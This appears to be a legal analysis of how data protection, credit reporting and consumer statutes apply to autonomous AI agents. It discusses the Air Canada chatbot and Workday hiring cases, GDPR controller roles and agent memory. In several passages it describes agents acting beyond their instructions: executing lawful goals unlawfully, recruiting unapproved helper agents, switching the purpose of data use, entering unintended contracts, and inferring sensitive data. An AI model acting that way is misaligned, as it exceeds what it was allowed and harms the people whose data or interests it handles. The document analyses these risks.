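# Applying Existing Data Protection and Consumer Statutes to Autonomous AI Agents

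## What autonomous agents do and which older laws they meet

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, process refunds and screen job applications. Individuals connect them to their inboxes and bank cards and let them book trips. Few statutes mention AI agents. So when an agent mishandles someone's data, turns down an applicant because of bad information or spends money its owner didn't mean to spend, regulators, courts and claimants mostly rely on older laws written for other purposes. In Europe that usually means data protection law. In the United States it means credit reporting law, state insurance codes, bans on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and separate statutes on payments, phone calls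 and recordings.

Lawyers can apply these statutes to agents without new legislation because most of them depend on what happened to a person (someone processed their data, refused them a job, or misled them about a price) and do not specify the technology involved. Some legislatures have also passed laws specifically for AI, the best known being the EU AI Act, but these do not replace the older statutes.

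### What makes software an agent

A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as an applicant's years of experience and test results, and returns a number. Other people collect the inputs and act on the number. A chatbot returns text, and the person reading it decides what to do next. An agent collects its own inputs, decides what to do with them and does it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave a working description of agentic AI in a January 2026 report. It expects an agentic system to show four capabilities to some extent: perception (taking in unstructured material), planning, action through tools or contact with other people and agents, and learning and memory. The ICO excludes chatbots that have no connection to external tools, though it has seen vendors sell those as "AI agents" too. The description has no legal force, and the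 law firm Slaughter and May points out in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* that the law does not define agentic AI.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an agent's language model as a planner in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The model breaks a request into subtasks, picks a tool for each one (a web search, a customer database, a mail server), sends the tool a request, and uses the result to choose the next step. Short-term memory holds the current task, while long-term memory is stored outside the model. The AEPD warns that calling this "learning" is misleading because the underlying model does not change. Instead, the system accumulates stored notes, some of which will concern identifiable people.

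In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say that only the human user has goal autonomy, the power to set the goal. The agent has solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. Most of the legal trouble comes from solution autonomy. A recruiter can give a lawful instruction and the agent can carry it out in an unlawful way that nobody foresaw. The ICO notes that finding out why the agent did so may take an intensive search through logs.

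Agents also vary in autonomy. The AEPD describes plans that range from a rigid coded sequence to open-ended ones in which the model chooses each step as it goes. How the law applies therefore depends on what the particular system did, to whom, and how much of that a person controlled, and very little on the label "agent."

### The parties and two running examples

Developers build the AI model or the agent. Deployers are firms that use an agent in their own business or service. Users give the agent its goal, and affected third parties feel the results without having had any say. An agent may have several developers, such as one that trains the model and another that turns it into a hiring product. Reed and colleagues describe the same chain, though they call the deployer a professional "user". Their main point is that nobody in the chain sees the whole. The model's developer knows its weaknesses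 but not how customers will use it, and the deployer often knows only the use.

A company's agent deals with other people, or makes decisions about them, on the company's behalf. For example, a recruiter might ask a hiring agent licensed by her employer for a shortlist of ten for a warehouse manager's job. The agent reads the applications, looks up the applicants online, perhaps buys a background file from a data vendor, scores everyone and emails rejections to those who fall short. Much of this is already close to practice. The ICO describes early recruitment agents that could write the job description, filter applicants, hold first interviews by chatbot and send feedback. The employer is the deployer, the recruiter is the user, and the applicants are the affected third parties, who may not know that the agent exists.

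A consumer's agent works for a private person. One example is an assistant connected to its owner's email and payment card. When the owner asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, the assistant searches the inbox for free dates, compares flights, pays for one and phones a hotel. The firm that supplies the assistant is usually both its developer and its deployer. The friends whose messages are in the inbox and the receptionist who answers the phone are third parties, and they are easy to overlook.

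The older statutes fit the hiring agent much better than the traveller's assistant, because most of them regulate businesses, such as the employer that uses the hiring agent. The traveller who uses the assistant is normally someone consumer law protects.

The gap is clearest in data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), does not apply to a natural person's "purely personal or household activity". The friends whose emails the assistant reads will therefore generally have no GDPR claim against the traveller. According to the European Commission's *What does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern*, the exemption ends where there is any connection to professional or commercial activity, so it does not cover a freelancer who uses the same assistant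 for client correspondence. The supplier is not exempt either, because recital 18 of the GDPR keeps firms that provide the means for household processing within the regulation. Anyone with a complaint about a consumer's agent has to direct it to the supplier, the shop or the bank rather than the user. Regulators have also written less about consumers' agents. The AEPD's 71-page guide sets aside agents in the domestic sphere, though it acknowledges that compliance questions may arise there too.

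### The statutes and their triggers

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and unfair treatment of consumers across most of the economy, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices unfair treatment in consumer finance.

| Statute | Date | Trigger | Enforcers | Where an agent meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (the UK keeps its own version) | Adopted 2016, applied from 2018 | Automated processing of personal data outside purely household activity | National data protection authorities; individuals in court | The hiring agent opens an application |
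| Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), US | 1970 | An outside agency supplies information on a person for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters | FTC, CFPB, bank and other federal regulators, state officials, individuals | The hiring agent draws on a vendor's file or score |
| State insurance codes, US | Various; Congress confirmed state control in 1945 | Selling or pricing insurance, or settling claims | State insurance regulators | An insurer's agent sets a premium or refuses a claim |
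| Unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) laws, US | Federal 1914, widened 1938; most states by the mid-1970s | An unfair or deceptive practice in trade | FTC; state attorneys general; consumers, under state law only | A supplier overstates what its assistant can do |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act, US | 1978 | An electronic transfer to or from a consumer's account | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators, individuals | The assistant pays by debit card |
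| Telephone Consumer Protection Act, US | 1991 | Certain calls by autodialler, or in an artificial or recorded voice, without the required consent | Federal Communications Commission, state attorneys general, people called | An agent phones someone in a synthetic voice |
| Wiretap and recording laws, US | Federal 1968, extended 1986; state laws such as California's of 1967 | Intercepting or recording a conversation without the required consent | Prosecutors, people recorded | An agent records or transcribes a call |

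The GDPR has the lowest threshold of these laws. An agent meets it by handling a name or an email address for a business. The AEPD treats the agent as a means of processing, like any other office system, and illustrates this with an employee's business trip. An office assistant could arrange the trip, or an outside travel agency, or an agent that finds the appointment in the employee's calendar and books everything itself. In the AEPD's view, the basic questions about purpose, legal basis and excess data have the same answers in each case. That is a sensible starting point, and it explains much of the appeal of old statutes. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison with human staff fully holds, since an agent's decisions follow a different process from a person's and are harder to predict. The two positions appear compatible on whether the GDPR applies, but they differ on how far a firm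 can comply with it.

The FCRA has a much narrower scope. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, a consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of living, and that somebody uses, or expects to use, in judging eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or a few other purposes. A consumer reporting agency is a person or firm that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, to supply reports to third parties. Neither definition mentions a technique, so software can do the assembling. But both require a supplier, so an employer whose own agent gathers information and keeps it in-house appears, on the text alone, to fall outside them. Refusing someone a job counts as an "adverse action", which can create a duty to notify the applicant.

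State insurance codes matter partly because some states' statutes on unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) don't apply to insurers. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a comparison of these statutes for the National Consumer Law Center, found that insurers were immune in 21 states. In those states, a policyholder mistreated by an insurer's agent depends largely on the insurance code and the official who administers it.

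UDAP laws are the broadest of the American statutes. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 originally dealt with competition, and Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. According to the CFPB's *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), the FTC helped draft a model act for the states in 1967, and 36 of them had passed laws based on it by 1971. Under the federal tests, as described in the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on who or what carried out the practice.

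The payment, call and recording statutes differ in that each applies to a single act. A consumer's agent poses a serious legal problem under them because they depend on permission: whether the account holder authorised the transfer, whether the person who answered had agreed to the call, and whether everyone whose consent the law requires knew about the recording. An assistant with standing access to a card and a phone line makes all of these questions harder to answer. Credit cards fall under a separate statute, the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which has its own limits on what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use.

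### How an old statute comes to cover agents

Regulators, courts and claimants stretch these statutes by four routes, and the routes differ greatly in how far they bind anyone.

**Guidance** is the quickest way to apply existing law to AI agents. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it, and it works through cases such as an agent that fails to apply a shop's extended returns policy when handling refunds. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* describes the document as not legally binding but useful for predicting how the CMA will enforce the law. The Act behind the guidance is binding, though, and the CMA can fine a firm up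 to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The ICO's January report carries less weight than the CMA's guidance, since the ICO says the report is not guidance. The statutory code on AI and automated decisions that the ICO is preparing will carry more, because the Data Protection Act 2018 requires courts to take such a code into account where it is relevant.

**Enforcement** binds the company it targets and has a weaker effect on others. Most companies that settle with the FTC sign a consent order without admitting liability. If they later violate the order, they owe civil penalties, but the FTC cannot use it to penalise a competitor for the same conduct. If the FTC instead litigates a case through its own administrative process and wins, it can seek penalties from firms that were never party to the case. It must prove that those firms actually knew the practice was unlawful, typically by showing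 that it sent them the decision or a summary.

States bring their own actions, sometimes under unexpected laws. Pennsylvania's Department of State relied on medical licensing rules when it accused Character.AI of letting companion chatbots pose as licensed psychiatrists. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) treats the case as significant because nearly every state has a licensing authority that could bring a similar one. As of July 2026 the claim was still an allegation, with the company's answer due by September, and it concerned chatbots rather than agents. The same legal theory would easily extend to an agent that offered treatment and then booked it.

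**Private litigation** can produce the most authoritative readings of a statute, but it is slow, and the questions courts decide depend on who sues. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties and may persuade other judges, while an appeal court's ruling binds the courts beneath it. In Europe, a Court of Justice ruling on the meaning of the GDPR binds courts in every member state. A settlement binds only those who sign it and doesn't resolve the legal question. Individuals can sue under the FCRA and, to varying degrees, under every state's UDAP law, but not under the FTC Act. The CFPB warned in 2025 that companies use compulsory arbitration clauses to keep consumers out of court.

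Rules made under an older statute bind everyone the statute covers, so the agency need not prove again, firm by firm, that a practice is unlawful. To define an unfair or deceptive practice by rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, describe it specifically and offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. A firm that breaks the rule owes civil penalties if it knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. It can owe consumers compensation even if it did not know. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* section, the CFPB writes most FCRA rules. Carter found that only about half the states let an agency make rules under their UDAP law.

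Even a rule can go no further than the statute that authorizes it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. If the CFPB issued a rule declaring every hiring agent a consumer reporting agency, a court would check the rule against its own reading of the statutory phrase "furnishing consumer reports to third parties". An employer that shares its agent's findings with nobody would have a good argument that the statute doesn't cover its agent.

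## Deciding who is legally responsible for an agent's act

An applicant rejected by a hiring agent cannot sue the agent, because software has no legal personality and cannot pay damages. The claim has to be against a person or company, and the candidates are the recruiter who typed the request, the employer that deployed the agent, the vendor that built it, and the separate firm that trained its model.

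Courts and regulators have readily rejected the argument that an AI agent, rather than the company using it, is responsible for the agent's act. Deciding whether the company is liable is harder, because an act can be attributed to a company that has not breached a duty. A company breaches some duties by producing the wrong result, and others only if it was careless or knew what was happening. An agent's unpredictability does not excuse a breach of the first kind, but it may help the company considerably when the duty is one of care.

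### The controller under the GDPR

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. In the hiring example the employer is the controller, and the vendor that hosts the agent is normally its processor.

The employer might object that it only asked for a shortlist, and that the agent chose to look up the applicants online and buy a background file. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent able to settle such matters is itself a decision about purposes and means, so they see no basis for the controller to disown what the agent does next. The AEPD, which classes the agent as a means of processing, reaches a similar result by treating the agent's autonomy as a design setting the controller chooses, ranging from an agent that only proposes actions to one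 that acts while a person watches.

Outside firms get their roles from what passes between them and the agent. The AEPD's analysis, applied to the hiring agent, gives roughly this:

| What the hiring agent does | Role of the outside firm |
|---|---|
| Runs entirely on the employer's own machines | No outside firm is involved |
| Looks up public holidays without identifying anyone | None under the GDPR |
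| Sends a CV to an outside language model for a summary | Processor |
| Runs as a service hosted by the vendor | Processor, perhaps with sub-processors of its own |
| Asks a past employer to confirm dates of employment | Separate controller |

These roles can shift. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reserves certain "essential" choices for the controller in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors: which data to process, about whom, for how long and who may see them. A processor may settle technical details. An agent with broad discretion makes some of those essential choices while it runs. If it stays within the employer's instructions, the roles don't change. But if the vendor has set the agent to keep every applicant's file to improve the vendor's own product, the vendor is making a controller's decision. Under Article 28 of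 the GDPR, a processor that does this is treated as a controller for that processing, even if the contract calls it a processor.

According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and recovering their supposed debts did lasting harm. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated, because no human had decided to, and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and said that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 over its handling of applicants' nationality. The system produced scores and did not plan or act like an agent, but it is hard to see why a system with more freedom would give its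 owner a better excuse.

Reed and colleagues also cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and several regulators' actions against Clearview AI, which scraped billions of facial images from the web. These cases are weaker evidence about deployers because OpenAI and Clearview had each built their own system, so neither could say that someone else had the relevant knowledge.

A controller can be responsible for a breach without being subject to a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, though it need not show that management knew about it. In another 2023 case, about a Lithuanian Covid app, the court held that a controller may be fined for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor pursued its own purposes or departed so far from the agreed arrangements that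 nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented. A controller could invoke that exception for a vendor's actions, but not easily for those of an agent it runs itself, because the agent is a tool and not a processor.

Reed and colleagues think the GDPR's apparently absolute duties soften further in practice. Regulators tend to treat firms that followed their guidance more leniently, and even good governance only reduces risk. They compare the resulting standard to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

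### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case comes from consumer law. Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but airline staff later said they could not. Moffatt claimed C$880, which was the difference in price, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* (2024).

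In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. The tribunal took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as simply part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

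The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by the passenger and a resulting loss. So besides attributing the chatbot's words to the airline, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. That was easy, because the correct policy was on the same website. A company whose agent made an unprecedented mistake after careful testing would have more room to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

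The decision carries little formal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for private-law scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem fair. The tribunal needed no new theory, and UK traders are in much the same position under the CMA's guidance, which puts an AI agent on the same footing as an employee.

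California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute does not make anyone strictly liable, so where a claim depends on negligence, a deployer can still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the harm.

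### Vendors as legal agents of the employer

Air Canada was sued over its own website, but job applicants usually deal with an employer while a vendor's software screens them. Derek Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, which supplies personnel systems. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through sites running Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes did not cover it.

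In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination at work define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and the legal agent was Workday, the company. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers cannot avoid their duties by delegating hiring to an outsider, and that several appeal courts had held outsiders liable when they took over functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is one of those functions, and Workday's tools allegedly took part in that decision and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. She found that the statutes do not distinguish between delegated work done by a person and delegated work done by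 a program.

She also said that a vendor is not the employer's legal agent unless its product takes part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and drops everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's vendor nor the email provider that carries the rejections is the employer's agent.

A vendor of a hiring agent that scores and rejects applicants would meet this test. The firm that trained the underlying general-purpose model probably would not, because no employer delegated hiring to it. The court also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not properly alleged that Workday found candidates for employers. The vendor of a more autonomous agent, one that searches the web for candidates and invites them to apply, might well qualify as an employment agency and so take on a second set of duties.

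Early in 2026 Judge Lin held in the Workday case that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026 she ruled on claims the plaintiffs had added under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which a business acting as an employer's legal agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Workday also objected that some plaintiffs lived outside California, but the judge found it enough that Workday had allegedly designed its tools, and carried out the screening and rejections, from its California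 headquarters.

If that reasoning holds, a rejected applicant would not need to prove a case against each employer separately, and a vendor could not avoid liability by pointing to customers who knew nothing. The judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. The judge also threw out a claim about Asian American applicants and struck a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools make no hiring decisions, and that they look only at job qualifications.

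Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, filed a brief in support of direct vendor liability. The theory depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, so it won't transfer automatically to laws that lack them. Applicants suing under the FCRA, as in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, have to show instead that the vendor is a consumer reporting agency.

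### Responsibility without knowledge or control

Suppose the firm that trained a model knows that the model tends to infer people's ages from their graduation dates, but doesn't know that anyone uses it for hiring. The employer knows which job it is filling and who applied, but not that the model infers age. The hiring vendor between them may know a little of both. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may be unaware of a risk like this: suppliers keep information confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created the risk, or the risk may come from combining components that each work acceptably alone, in which case nobody sees it until the agent is running.

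They conclude that holding firms responsible on the basis that people can foresee and control the risks "may become increasingly unworkable". They accept that regulators can hold deployers responsible and would keep the deployer as the main responsible party. But they argue that the usual justification, that the deployer could have known about the harm and prevented it, is often untrue.

Under the common law, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. The claim that legal responsibility for human agents and machines depends on foreseeability and precautions understates this rule. But the rule requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software cannot be negligent, so comparing agents to employees doesn't fully answer the claim. A court must either look for carelessness by some person or apply a statute that doesn't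 require it.

The better reply is that a firm that pays for its agent's mistakes, whether or not it foresaw them, has reason to test the agent before buying it, limit what it can reach, keep logs and switch it off when it misbehaves. The federal appeals court for the western states made this argument about human staff in *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), reasoning that an employer that has paid damages for an employee's discrimination will quickly correct the employee. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes that argument in the Workday order. After the June ruling, Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) similarly recommended that employers find out how the screening tools rank people, audit the results, and negotiate warranties, indemnities and audit rights with vendors.

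Reed and colleagues themselves point out that close monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, so firms have a reason to prefer ignorance. This strengthens the reply, because the problem is serious where liability depends on what the firm knew but much smaller where the firm is liable either way. There, ignorance saves the firm nothing on compensation and leaves the fault uncorrected, though it may still reduce fines, because these require proof of intent or negligence.

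The incentive argument fails where the deployer can't fix the fault. Judge Lin declined to extend *Miller* to Workday partly because the complaint did not suggest that customers had tight control over Workday's tools. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without vendor liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Employers can change vendors, but they cannot retrain the model, and small employers rarely have the bargaining power to demand an audit.

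Strict attribution to the deployer therefore seems right for the choices a deployer makes, such as what the agent may do and whose data it may open. It works poorly for defects built in earlier, where the Workday theory puts pressure on a firm that can fix them. Reed and colleagues would go further and regulate the supply chain directly.

### Agents that recruit other agents

Both arguments assume that the deployer chose its suppliers, but an agent can choose suppliers too. The hiring agent might pass an applicant's file to an outside agent that offers to verify qualifications, and that agent might pass it to another. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may recruit untrustworthy helpers.

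The GDPR's rules on delegation assume contracts signed in advance. Article 28 requires a contract between controller and processor, and the processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and it stays fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. An agent that picks a helper mid-task may skip all of these steps. The applicant can still hold the employer responsible for releasing the file, but the employer may have no contract with the firm that received it and may not know which firm that was.

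To prevent this situation, the AEPD expects the controller to design and document the data flows, identify every outside party and its role, and restrict the agent to approved services. It also warns that an agent could give consent or enter contracts on behalf of a user or organisation, creating legal relationships that nobody intended. A list of approved services would solve most of the problem, but it would also remove some of the freedom for which the firm bought the agent, so firms will be tempted to keep the list long.

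### Private users and the missing controller

A consumer's agent may have no responsible deployer of the usual kind. A traveller who has an assistant read their inbox decides the purpose of the processing, as a controller does, but the household exemption takes private activity outside the GDPR. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the assistant does. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public footpath fell outside the exemption, because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. The same judgment accepted that private correspondence and address books stay within it, even when they contain other people's details. The exemption therefore probably covers an assistant that searches old emails for free dates, but probably not one that posts a friend's travel plans on a public website.

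Where the exemption applies, the supplier's role is difficult to determine because Recital 18 keeps the supplier within the GDPR without specifying whether it is a controller or a processor. If it is only a processor working for an exempt traveller, it must keep the friends' messages secure, but nobody has to tell the friends about the processing or have a legal basis for it. If it is a controller, it must tell the friends about the processing, have a legal basis for it and answer their requests for access.

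The answer may differ between operations. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, the Court of Justice held that a firm can be a controller for some stages of processing and not for others. By that logic, the supplier looks like a controller when it decides how long the assistant's memory lasts or whether to train models on what it stores, and more like a processor when it runs a search the traveller asked for. A friend who wants to know what the assistant has kept can write to the supplier, but it may well reply that it holds the messages only on the traveller's behalf.

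## Checking how an agent collects, uses and exposes personal data

If the supplier of the traveller's assistant is a controller, at least for the assistant's memory, it must do more for a friend whose messages are in the inbox than tell her about the processing and answer her requests. It also needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, must limit what the assistant takes in and how long it keeps it, and must assess the risk before launch if that risk is high.

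Two regulators have applied these duties to agents in detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the guide from Spain's AEPD as the first by an EU authority to analyse agents' architecture as well as their output. The guide doesn't cover domestic use, so applying its advice to a consumer's assistant takes some extrapolation. The UK's ICO offers only "early thoughts" in its January report, which is not formal guidance.

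### A legal basis and a purpose

The GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. The supplier can usually rely on its contract with the traveller to process the traveller's own data. The friend has no such contract, the traveller cannot consent for her, and the supplier has no practical way to ask every correspondent for consent before the assistant opens the inbox. That leaves legitimate interests, which the AEPD says requires a clearly identified interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a check that the other person's rights don't outweigh it.

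In 2020, the European Data Protection Board addressed a similar problem with apps that read people's bank accounts, because a bank statement also shows who paid the customer. It called these people "silent parties" and accepted that an app provider's interest in serving its customer could justify handling their data, provided that the provider did not reuse the data for its own ends. By analogy, there is probably a legal basis for an assistant to search old messages for free dates, but probably not for a supplier to mine the same messages for advertising.

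The GDPR requires "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and forbids later use that is incompatible with them. Purposes are easy to state for a flight-booking tool but harder for a general assistant, which does whatever its owner asks for next. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that it becomes difficult to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or why. In the *Data protection and privacy risks* chapter of its January report, the ICO warns that firms may respond by writing purposes broad enough to cover everything. It recommends a separate purpose for each stage of processing.

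The agent can also change the purpose for which it uses data while it works. An assistant looking for a free weekend might read a long exchange about a friend's divorce, infer that she will be short of money, and filter out expensive hotels. When a human controller wants to reuse data, it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are and what the reuse could do to the person. The AEPD adds that the controller must inform people before the new use begins. An agent can switch purposes in seconds without anyone making this assessment.

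The supplier could treat each instruction as its own purpose. If the customer asked for a free weekend, the assistant could open the calendar and search recent messages, but only until the task ended. No court has decided whether "carrying out the customer's instructions" is a specific enough purpose, but a supplier that could show that its assistant's access was tied to those instructions would have a much better case than one whose assistant always had access to the whole inbox.

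### How much the assistant may read

Data minimisation means processing only the data the purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the whole list and expose everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee. A human assistant faces the same choice, so the AEPD sees this as a question of design and instructions. It also applies the principle to each operation within a task. An agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it.

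Suppliers have a commercial reason to give agents broad access to information, because more context tends to produce better results. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured letting users open up access gradually as the system proved itself, while others wanted agents to have a wide range of information from the start. The ICO says organisations must not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later, but it admits that it is unclear which technical measures will let agents do their jobs and stay within the rules.

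Agents can also reduce the amount of personal data involved. The AEPD notes that an employee who books travel through websites leaves behind cookies and a profile, which using an agent may avoid. It also suggests putting small language models between the steps of a task to remove personal data.

Special category data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, are the most difficult part of an inbox. The GDPR bans processing them unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. The traveller can give explicit consent for their own data, but not for a friend's message about her surgery. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, such as the name of a spouse. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that if a firm collects a mixed set of data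 without separating the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, whether or not the firm was looking for sensitive information.

Read literally, those rulings mean that a supplier acting as controller has no obvious exception covering the friend's surgery. Email hosts that scan messages for their own purposes have the same problem, and regulators have not forced them to stop, so practice appears looser than the case law. Still, this looks like the weakest point in the legal case for inbox assistants.

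An agent can also generate sensitive data that nobody gave it. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether their agent could infer special category data, even if its purpose is unrelated, and to consider restricting its ability to do so. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work unless people have a real choice, such as a version of the service that runs without the sensitive data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's actions can also reveal sensitive information even when it transmits none. For example, an assistant that asks several hotels about rooms near a particular cancer clinic reveals something about its owner.

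### People who do not know the assistant exists

A controller that obtains someone's data from another source must inform that person within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact them. It is exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then take other steps, such as publishing the information. Suppliers of inbox assistants will probably rely on this exemption and post a privacy notice on a website the friend has no reason to visit. The ICO calls this problem "invisible processing", and it leaves people unable to exercise their rights over processing they have never heard of. When the assistant writes to the friend, the supplier has no such excuse, because it could include a short notice and a link in the message.

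Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed the position of these third parties on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), after several weeks of talks with global technology companies that it did not name. The Commission heads cross-border cases against these companies as their lead authority, generally because they have their main EU base in Ireland. It said that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to potentially some of the most private data about a person. It added that people who write to the agent's user are likely to know nothing of the agent or of what it may do with their data.

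Several of the companies had planned to train their AI models on data that agents and other personalised tools draw from private messages. The Data Protection Commission obtained commitments that they will not do so. It said that such training seriously intrudes on the private space of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR, and it promised to hold the companies to these commitments, with further regulatory action if necessary. The Commission took this firm position although the European Data Protection Board had accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can, in principle, justify training models on personal data.

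The position on special category data is less complete. The Data Protection Commission told the companies that they may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it, but the talks continue. The Commission also said that connecting agents to services holding health data carries significant risks, but did not say that companies must stop. It reminded people of their right to opt out of model training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. This reminder is more useful to the traveller than to the friend, who may have no account with the supplier and may not know there is anything to opt out of.

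The Data Protection Commission limited the statement to training. It did not say which legal basis lets an assistant read a message from the user's friend to answer it, how the supplier should inform the friend, or how long the assistant may store what the friend wrote. The Commission and its European counterparts will keep assessing training and other issues around agents. The commitments are also not a formal, reasoned decision that a court could review or other companies could follow.

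### Memory, logs and requests from individuals

The AEPD separates an agent's working memory from its logs. Long-term working memory can hold facts, past events and rules for doing tasks. The traveller's assistant might store the fact that Ana is vegetarian, a record of the last trip with her, and a rule to avoid restaurants that serve pork when booking for the Thursday group. If Ana asks the supplier to erase her data, a search for her name will find the fact and the trip. It may miss the rule, which could still reveal her religion to anyone who knows who is in the group.

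An agent's memory can range from a single store, where the agent decides what to use, to one that the controller divides by purpose, case and user. The AEPD does not prescribe one arrangement, but wants at least the contexts of different purposes kept apart so that, for example, a password supplied for one task cannot surface in another. It recommends expiry dates, regular purging of stale entries and a way to switch persistent memory off. Telling the agent to disregard stored data does not count as switching memory off, because the data are still there.

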